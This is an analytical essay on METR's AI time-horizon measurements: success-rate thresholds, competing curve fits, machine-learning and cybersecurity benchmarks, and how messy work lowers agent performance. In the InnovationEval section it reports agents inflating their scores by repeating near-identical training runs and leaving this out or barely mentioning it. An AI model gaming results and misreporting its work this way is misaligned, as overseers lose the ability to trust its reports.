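METR's headline numbers are for 50% success, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters set their thresholds at 80%. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. Some work needs a success rate much higher than 80%, but METR doesn't report a horizon at 99% because it is too short and uncertain.

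### Three horizons from one curve

METR reads all of an agent's horizons off the same fitted curve, on which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, b, each time the task doubles in length. The log-odds are 0 at 50% success, 1.386 at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and 4.595 at 99% (odds of 99 to 1). Dividing the log-odds by b gives the number of doublings between the stricter horizon and the 50% one:

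log₂(50% horizon / horizon at p) = log(p/(1−p)) / b

GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes are 2.454 doublings apart, so b = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565. This puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute, 4.595 / 0.565 ≈ 8.1 doublings below the 50% horizon.

The 99% horizon depends heavily on the slope. If b were 0.76, as in the earlier worked example, the horizon would be about two minutes. METR has too little data to estimate each model's slope well, so the half-minute figure is rough.

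### A constant chance of failure

A simpler curve gives a less severe answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then declines the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon, H, is the agent's half-life:

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/H)

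If a task is twice as long, the agent faces the same risk of failure twice, so its chance of success is squared. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The logistic curve gives higher success rates on long tasks. With GPT-5's slope, it gives 36% at twice the 50% horizon.

In Ord's model, the horizon at success rate p is H × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where H is the 50% horizon. The horizon is 0.32 of H at 80%, 0.15 at 90% and about 1/69 at 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord estimates that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If horizons double every four months, those delays shrink to about seven months and two years.

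We would expect a constant failure rate if a long task were a chain of small steps that all had to succeed, and the agent never recovered from a mistake. Ord drew the resulting curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fit about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate implies.

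A constant failure rate fits later models less well. GPT-5's ratio was 0.18, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes instead of the predicted 44. A constant rate doesn't fit people either. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%.

### A failure rate that falls during the task

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task:

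chance of success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

If k = 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but k hardly changed.

This table shows what the three curves imply for GPT-5. The logistic and Weibull curves go through both published horizons, which requires setting the Weibull's k to about 0.67. The constant-rate curve can match only one horizon, and here it matches the 50% horizon.

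| Success rate | Logistic | Constant failure rate | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min | 137 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min | 8 min |
| 99% | 29 sec | 2 min | 14 sec |

The logistic and Weibull figures for 99% differ by only a factor of two here because both curves must pass through the same two points. The gap can be much wider when each curve is fitted separately to all the runs. In one of Ord's examples, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord reports that the logistic fits the data slightly better, and in METR's March note the two curves predicted held-out results about equally well. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible account of how agents fail, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

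A falling failure rate might mean that agents settle into a task and correct their early mistakes. It could also come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty, as Ord pointed out in the original paper. If some tasks are much riskier per minute than others, the agent fails most of the risky ones early. The surviving attempts are mostly on safer tasks, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate on each task is constant. Averaging might also explain the difference between people and agents, because METR's human curve pools contractors of different ability. So the low k for people is only weak evidence that they recover from mistakes better than agents.

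### Whether the published 80% horizons are too long

Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also claims that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI, so "80% success" could mean two things. What Moss calls the "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from all those of that length.

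The two definitions agree at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the marginal horizon is shorter, because a very hard task can cut the chance of success from 80% to almost nothing, while a very easy one can only raise it to 100%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because someone handing an agent a task doesn't know whether it is one of the hard ones.

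A METR researcher replied in the discussion that METR's method is already closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the logistic curve to all runs on tasks near a given length, both hard and easy, so the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. For a model the researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and five for the marginal one, while METR's was 42.

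A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition was right, but had built a similar statistical model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the human times for real differences in difficulty, since a task with a badly wrong time looks unusually hard or easy for its length. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's horizons as typical ones, and said that any estimate of 80% horizons from the public data would depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

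One of Barry's tests in the March note estimates success at each task length from runs on tasks of similar length, without assuming a logistic curve or an average difficulty, so it comes close to measuring the marginal horizon directly. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, almost the same as METR's curve. Barry's other alternatives mostly lengthened recent models' 80% horizons, by up to 100%, and correcting for errors in the human times would add perhaps another 20%. Leaving out the public tasks shortened many of these horizons, but by much less than a factor of ten. Moss chose the right definition, but the factor of ten is probably an artefact.

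Even if Moss were right, the forecast would move less than the size of the correction suggests. Switching from the typical to the marginal horizon delayed the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030 with steady exponential growth, and from February 2028 to January 2029 with accelerating growth.

### Whether 80% horizons have grown as fast

The time horizons at 80% and 50% success appear to have grown at about the same rate. Ord quotes doubling times from METR's original paper of 213 days for the 80% horizon and 212 days, give or take about 40, for the 50% horizon. More recently, between GPT-5.2 and the early Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew by a factor of 2.8 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.9.

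Individual models can look like exceptions. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with five or six times for GPT-5.2 and Mythos Preview. Much of that gap came from a few failures on easy tasks. Excluding its failures on tasks under 15 minutes nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours. With one slope for all models, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was about fivefold.

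If all models share the same slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate. The shared-slope version predicted held-out results best, which is a reason not to forecast a separate 80% trend. A forecaster can instead add a fixed delay to the 50% trend. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so the delay is eight to ten months if horizons double every four months. If GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap, its 50% horizon of about 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours.

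### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but can't check this with its present tasks. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would get a perfect score on 30 different tasks about three times in four. METR's January note says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. With 300 tasks, a perfect score would be evidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all.

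Running the same tasks more often would only measure the agent's reliability on those tasks, and the failures that matter may come from a kind of task METR didn't include.

The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them have a broken scoring program or an impossible instruction, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. For current agents, many of the tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says very short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on.

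Agents may also have a basic rate of careless errors that doesn't depend on task length. Barry tried a curve in which the success rate never goes above 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability has found that people fail at trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100 times. If an agent's success rate could never go above 98%, it would have no 99% horizon, however many times its 50% horizon doubled. METR's data can't rule out such a limit.

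### When half is enough

The success rate an agent needs to be useful for research depends mostly on how easily someone can tell a good result from a bad one. For example, if an agent tries to speed up training code, a program can time the new code and check that its output is the same. A team can then run the agent many times and keep the best version, so a success rate well below 50% may be good enough.

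This works less well when the agent keeps failing on the same tasks. Among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third, so another attempt helped only on the third with mixed results. The next table compares GPT-5 with an agent whose attempts are independent, assuming that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved if attempts are independent | Tasks solved with GPT-5's pattern |
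|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

The limit of two-thirds is a little too pessimistic. METR runs each task only six or eight times, so a task that the agent solves once in 20 attempts would usually count as one it always fails. Given hundreds of attempts, the agent would solve some of those tasks. But the tendency for repeated runs to give the same result isn't peculiar to GPT-5, since Nguyen and Fithian found it across 26 AI models.

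Checking takes time too. Suppose each task would take a researcher ten hours, and checking an agent's result takes one. If attempts were independent, the researcher could rerun the agent until it succeeded and would spend an average of two hours per task. With GPT-5's pattern, a researcher who let the agent try once and then did the failures by hand would spend an average of six hours per task. Allowing a second attempt reduces the average to five hours and 40 minutes, a third doesn't change it, and a fourth increases it. Even if a program did all the checking, the researcher would still have to do a third of the tasks by hand, which averages three hours and 20 minutes across all tasks.

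A 50% success rate is useful for work that is easy to check, but retries alone don't raise it to 90%. A hint from the researcher, or an AI model with different weaknesses, may help more than running the same agent again.

### When errors go unnoticed

Much research can't be checked quickly. For example, a bug that leaks test questions into the training data makes a method look better than it is, and the researcher may plan the next three weeks of experiments around the false result.

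Suppose a month-long project consists of 20 parts of a little over eight hours each, and an uncorrected error in any part ruins the conclusion. For the project to have an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion, each part needs a 98.9% chance of being right, since 0.989 to the 20th power is about 0.8. If reviewers catch and fix some errors, each part can be less reliable. The table converts the required reliability into a 50% horizon, first with GPT-5's logistic slope and then with Ord's constant failure rate.

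| Errors caught and fixed | Success needed on each part | 50% horizon needed, logistic | 50% horizon needed, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 2,060 hours | 520 hours |
| Half | 97.8% | 870 hours | 260 hours |
| Nine in ten | 88.9% | 110 hours | 50 hours |

Compared with no review, review that catches nine errors in ten shortens the required horizon by a factor of about nineteen on the logistic curve, from about a year of human work to less than three weeks, and by a factor of about ten on the other curve. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is close to the lowest figure in the table and about a fiftieth of the highest. All these figures are rough, because they assume that errors in different parts are independent and that GPT-5's slope still applies to much longer tasks. Still, better review could bring automated research closer by as much as several doublings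 of the horizon, unless the reviewing takes people so long that it cancels the gain.

Human researchers make unnoticed errors too, so a 99% success rate may be more than the people an agent would replace can achieve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes this objection to any fixed success rate. But if Hamilton's estimates are right, an agent with the same 50% horizon as people would still succeed less often on long projects. On a task ten times as long as that horizon, people (k = 0.37) would have about a 20% chance of success and the agent (k = 0.6) about 6%. The human k comes from contractors whose failures METR considers unreliable, so the size of people's advantage is very uncertain.

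## Machine-learning research engineering compared with other kinds of work

METR measured its trend mostly on general software tasks, and only a few of the original tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research-engineering problems. A forecast of automated AI research based on this trend therefore uses a growth rate measured mostly on other kinds of work. The forecast date will be wrong if agents improve at machine learning faster or more slowly than at the other tasks.

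### What RE-Bench found

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024. Each of its seven environments gives the participant starting code, graphics chips for experiments and a score to improve. In one, the participant has to make a training script run faster without changing the model it produces. In another, they run small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too large to try.

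METR scaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong solution prepared in advance gets 1. Of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, 82% scored above 0, and 24% matched or beat the prepared solution.

With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. For the experts' 32-hour score, METR took the best result from several separate attempts totalling 32 hours, and it let the agents divide up their time in the same way.

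Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helps most when time is short. One agent wrote a faster routine for a graphics chip than any of the experts did. But agents gained less than the experts from each additional hour.

On RE-Bench, the experts overtook the agents at around eight hours, although no model at the time had a 50% horizon of even one hour on METR's wider suite. These numbers are compatible because METR calculated them differently. For RE-Bench, it compared agents with people who had the same amount of time, and counted each side's best attempt. A horizon depends on how often an agent reaches a fixed pass mark.

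By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could reach the pass mark almost every time on the four RE-Bench tasks that Barry examined. METR's general curve predicts that a model with a 12-hour horizon will succeed on fewer than 60% of eight-hour tasks. Four tasks are too few to show that agents are better at research engineering than at other software work, but they give no sign that agents are worse at it. They also can't show how far ahead the newest agents are, because the pass mark is only the average human result.

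### Horizons on machine-learning tasks alone

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model has to train a program to recognise which of five shapes lies among 512 scattered points. The model writes a single script, which must finish within two minutes on one graphics chip.

The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to time people and instead asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores from 25% to 95%. With those guesses as the human times, the time horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Across ten successive leading models, it doubled every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8).

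That growth rate agrees with METR's figure of 129 days (4.2 months) for models since 2023. But the horizons are much longer than METR's, which are about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

Most of the difference probably comes from the guessed times. The four language models' guesses sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own guesses for three of the tasks, made before seeing the models' guesses, were a third as long for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by three to eight gives about five to 13 hours, which includes METR's estimate. The same adjustment lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months.

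The adjustment relies on one person's guesses about three tasks, and the unadjusted times gave more consistent horizons across the different scores, so some of the difference may be real. The difference also depends partly on whose times are used, because a researcher without AI takes longer than the RE-Bench experts, who could use AI.

Even with the unadjusted times, the horizons weren't fully consistent. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when success required a high score than when a low score was enough, so tasks that take people equally long were not equally hard for it. The creator thinks this is because one task might need a brilliant idea and little code, while another needs a lot of routine code and no deep insight. A person could spend the same time on both, but AI would have a huge advantage on the routine one. If this is right, a benchmark with too much routine code makes agents look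 closer to doing research than they are.

### METR's comparison of different fields

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). It uses published scores from nine existing benchmarks, together with data on Tesla's driver-assistance software. Few of the benchmarks had proper human timings, so METR used substitutes.

| Data | Kind of work | Source of the human times |
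|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Experts' time notes, supplied with the benchmark |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Guesses based on the length of the exam |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | A rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Estimates collected by OpenAI |
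| OSWorld | Using a computer from screenshots | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| RLBench | Robot tasks | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla | Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds |

METR fitted its usual curve to benchmarks that reported results for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups. For benchmarks that reported only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

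The assumed slope can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people four minutes and the other half take 64. An agent that scores 50% overall has a horizon of 16 minutes whatever the slope. For an agent that scores 90%, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about six hours, but a slope of 0.9 gives a little over three. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the best agents on the easiest benchmarks. When METR tried this method on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, the method made progress look faster than the detailed data did.

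In science questions, contest mathematics and programming, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle, with a horizon of around 100 minutes and a doubling time of around four months. Progress was exponential or slightly faster than exponential in every field where METR could estimate a trend.

Twofold or threefold differences within this group probably mean little, because consistent timing errors alone could produce them. METR's methods also differed between fields. For AIME, it divided each question's time by the estimated share of people who would solve it, which made the hardest question count as about ten times as long. It did not adjust the times in its own suite this way, so the mathematics horizons look longer by comparison.

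Such timing errors barely affect the growth rates, so the similarity of those rates is stronger evidence. But benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks. METR also suspects that people tend to create benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Both effects would make growth look faster and more uniform than it is across work in general. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, adds that few benchmarks report human times, so the trend is hard to check on the rest.

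### When longer tasks aren't harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models.

Video-MME failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may need only a few facts from it. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the slow decline, METR ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which marks the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts had little or no effect on accuracy either.

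Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at a job was not significantly related to how much the client paid.

LiveCodeBench has the opposite problem, because models' success rates fell so steeply from easy to hard problems. If success declined with task length at the rate seen in METR's suite, the hard problems would have to take people 40 times as long as the easy ones to explain the drop, but METR's rule of thumb puts them at five times as long. Hard programming puzzles are evidently harder for reasons besides length, so improvement on them is difficult to express in minutes of human working time.

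The length of an agent's own run also can't replace human time as a measure of task length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

### Computer use and driving

Computer use was the clearest exception. In March 2025, the best models' horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were around two minutes, about 50 times shorter than in the other fields. Timing errors can't plausibly explain a gap that large, though its exact size is uncertain because METR had no detailed results for either benchmark.

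Agents did poorly partly because they had trouble using a mouse. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had made a sensible plan. Inaccurate clicks don't explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

METR estimated that time horizons for computer use were about two years behind those in the other fields and growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 would have reached about an hour by November 2026. Recent results are at least compatible with rapid progress. According to *where's my ten minute agi*, the best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, compared with about 73% for people, whose median time was 112 seconds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6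 Sol. The two versions of OSWorld aren't directly comparable, and the newer tasks seem to be much longer, since Astra spends about 40 minutes on each. Those 40 minutes are the model's time, so they can't be converted into a horizon.

The time horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR estimated it from reports of how far Tesla's software drives before a person takes over. It assumed a constant risk of failure, which makes the 50% horizon 0.69 times the average time between takeovers. The estimate is evidence only about Tesla, because Waymo was probably far ahead but didn't publish the data METR needed. Drivers may also have used the software only where they expected it to work.

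How much a lagging skill delays the forecast depends heavily on its growth rate. A horizon 50 times shorter than those of the leading skills is 5.6 doublings behind. If it doubles every four months, it reaches their current level in slightly under two years. At Tesla's rate, it takes more than nine. METR notes that the date of automated AI research will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. The main examples of short horizons in the comparison were OSWorld and WebArena. Accurate clicking is unlikely to be among the last skills automated, since most research engineering happens in code, but the comparison shows little about how quickly other weak skills will improve.

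### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more horizon estimates than most other fields. In mid-2025, Peters applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks (*ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, 2025). The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters's follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists the main weaknesses: the models got only one attempt at each task, and the human times relied on estimates.

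A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of roughly three hours. Time horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

These two estimates can't belong to one trend. Going from six minutes to three hours in about eight months would require doubling about every month and a half, several times faster than either study found. At Peters's own rate, six minutes would have grown to only 18 in eight months. Most of the remaining tenfold gap must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and how each study ran its models.

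The amount of computation allowed per task can make a large difference. Lyptus first allowed two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. When it reran GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million tokens on the tasks the model had failed, the horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Some of it may come from the second attempt itself, since the model kept credit for its earlier successes. METR normally gives agents enough computation that more wouldn't help. So Opus 4.6's horizons of three hours in cybersecurity and 12 hours on METR's suite don't show that it was four times worse at hacking.

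The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has also shortened its estimate considerably. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons in cybersecurity were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. The studies disagree about how long the horizons are and exactly how fast they are growing, but the cybersecurity results give little reason to doubt that growth outside ordinary software has been fast.

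Longer simulated attacks show a similar trend up to early 2026. UK AISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert an estimated 14 hours. With a budget of ten million tokens, models completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. The best single run completed about six hours of the expert's work. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and UK AISI saw no point at which extra computation stopped helping.

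### Mathematics and science

In METR's comparison, models' time horizon on Mock AIME doubled about every three months, one of the fastest trends. Time horizons in mathematics are now hard to measure because models fail too few problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Science questions had started to cause the same difficulty by 2025. The best models' success on GPQA Diamond no longer depended on how long a question took an expert, so METR could not measure their horizons reliably.

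Benchmark scores that don't measure task length can still show that a model is better at some kinds of work than others. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. When METR hasn't tested a model, forecasters sometimes estimate its time horizon from its overall ECI. Because Astra's overall score of 166 is higher than its software score, this method would make its software time horizon look slightly too long.

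The recent mathematics horizon in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures something much narrower, which is what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning before it answers. That horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and UK AISI got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. With its reasoning and tools, the same model has a horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks. A single model can therefore have horizons that differ by a factor of about a hundred, though the two suites contain different tasks. The shorter horizon is relevant to how much a model can work out without visible reasoning, but it doesn't indicate when agents will do research.

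Good results in mathematics may not extend to research as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but its evidence came mainly from programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers can't be checked this way.

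### Whether scored engineering stands in for research

Participants in RE-Bench work on a problem that someone else has chosen and knows can be solved within a day. Epoch AI's InnovationEval is more demanding because agents must find a new method themselves, though scoring is still automatic. Owen and Bye (2026) report its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

Epoch AI chose a recent human discovery called SDPO, a technique in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model a strong existing method to start from and 3,000 GPU-hours. The models had to invent a technique, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next, without internet access.

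Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. The figure drops to 15% after accounting for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% came from methods that were not new to Sol. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

Both agents also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting good ones. Scores vary between runs by chance, so this can make even a useless method look effective. With a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the true mean. The agents recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them at all. An automatic score is only good protection against mistakes if the agent can't keep repeating runs until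 one scores well by chance.

As well as lacking originality, the agents had trouble carrying out a long experimental project, even when they knew the idea or could read about it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several poor results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original.

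InnovationEval has covered only one discovery so far, and it sets a high standard because journals and conferences publish the ideas that worked. Many human researchers given the same starting point and budget would presumably also fail to match a successful paper. Nobody knows how many hours the discovery took, so the result can't be placed on METR's scale. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

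Still, Opus 4.6 could match an expert's day of work on several of RE-Bench's set problems in February, while newer models fell far short on a complete project in the same field months later. Both kinds of task had a number to improve, so automatic scoring can't explain the whole difference. An agent working on a set problem gets frequent feedback and can discard bad attempts without losing much. In a research project, a single test of an idea may use up a good part of the budget, and the agent has to judge whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a faulty implementation.

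Machine-learning benchmarks therefore support using METR's growth rate for research engineering, but the horizon needed to automate research must allow for this other work. Estimates from inside AI companies suggest the allowance could be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

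## How results change on messy work and work that needs judgment

The tasks behind METR's graph are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues name five differences:

- A program scores every result, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it depends on sensible value judgments.
- No task involves working with or against other agents.
- Few tasks make the agent ration a limited resource.
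- Few punish a single mistake, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess.
- The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

Real work also depends on project context that experienced employees know but the task description leaves out. Some of it requires judgment about questions with no checkable answer. METR has run experiments on most of these differences, and in nearly all of those experiments agents do worse as the work becomes more realistic. The effect on the forecast depends on whether this performance gap is stable or growing.

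### A fixed gap or a growing one

If the horizon on real work is always a tenth of the benchmark horizon, it reaches every threshold with the same delay. If it instead doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay is greater for longer thresholds.

The table shows how much later the horizon on real work would reach three thresholds under each assumption. The estimates start from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and use a doubling time of four months on benchmark tasks.

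| Threshold horizon | Delay if the real-work horizon is a tenth as long | Delay if it starts at 40 hours but doubles every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 13 months | 8 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 13 months | 23 months |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | 13 months | 50 months |

One measurement of the gap isn't enough to tell whether it is constant or growing. A tenfold gap might always have been there, or it might have opened over a little more than two years because one horizon doubled every four months and the other every eight. Distinguishing the two requires results from the same kind of messy work at several dates, which few experiments have.

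### Messiness ratings

The broadest test uses METR's own tasks. Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that might make real work harder for an agent, and gave the task a point for each one it had. Some features concern the environment, such as a limited number of queries or an opponent that exploits weak play. Others concern the goal, such as scoring rules that the instructions only partly state.

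The definitions are fairly strict. For example, a task gets the point for irreversible mistakes only if a person near the bottom of the qualified range would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work. The mistake must also lower the best score that person could still achieve.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness. After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues found that each extra point lowered agents' success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

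That penalty is roughly equivalent to a shorter horizon. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task of average messiness, one more point of messiness lowers its chance to about 42%. At METR's average slope of 0.6, making the task about one and a half times as long would have the same effect. For larger differences, the result depends on whether each point lowers the chance of success by the same number of percentage points or lowers the log-odds by the same amount. The table shows both versions, with the delay each implies if the horizon doubles every four months.

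| Messiness score | Same percentage points per point | Same log-odds per point |
|---|---|---|
| 8, the upper limit in METR's suite | Horizon divided by 11 (14 months) | Horizon divided by 6 (10 months) |
| 9, the low end for writing a good research paper | Divided by 55 (23 months) | Divided by 9 (13 months) |
| 15, the high end for a research paper | Success rate below zero | Divided by 86 (26 months) |

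The percentage-point version fails at high scores, and any estimate above a score of eight is extrapolation. But even an 86-fold penalty would delay the forecast by only about two years if the penalty stayed constant.

There is some evidence for the fixed-multiple reading. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier group and a cleaner group and tracked success rates from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks of under an hour, the rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups. The messier group showed no plateau and no sign of much slower progress. This is the best support for the reading because it covers more than two years of models.

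This comparison is not conclusive for research. The messier tasks were messy only relative to the rest of a suite in which a program scores nearly everything. They also tended to be longer, so there were few short, messy tasks to compare. The people who chose the 16 features had already seen where models struggled. Kwa and colleagues say this probably makes the penalty look too large, and that the penalty may not apply well to models from much earlier or later.

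A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. One HCAST task asks for a fact from a particular report in a set of folders. METR made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names, and no longer saying which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the file more often.

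The runs METR read closely suggest two more specific weaknesses. Agents had trouble when they couldn't easily check their work. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required guessing a hidden function while limiting the number of tests. Agents also tended not to look for information until something failed. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file explaining how to use a piece of software, but agents typically guessed the commands first and read the file only after an error.

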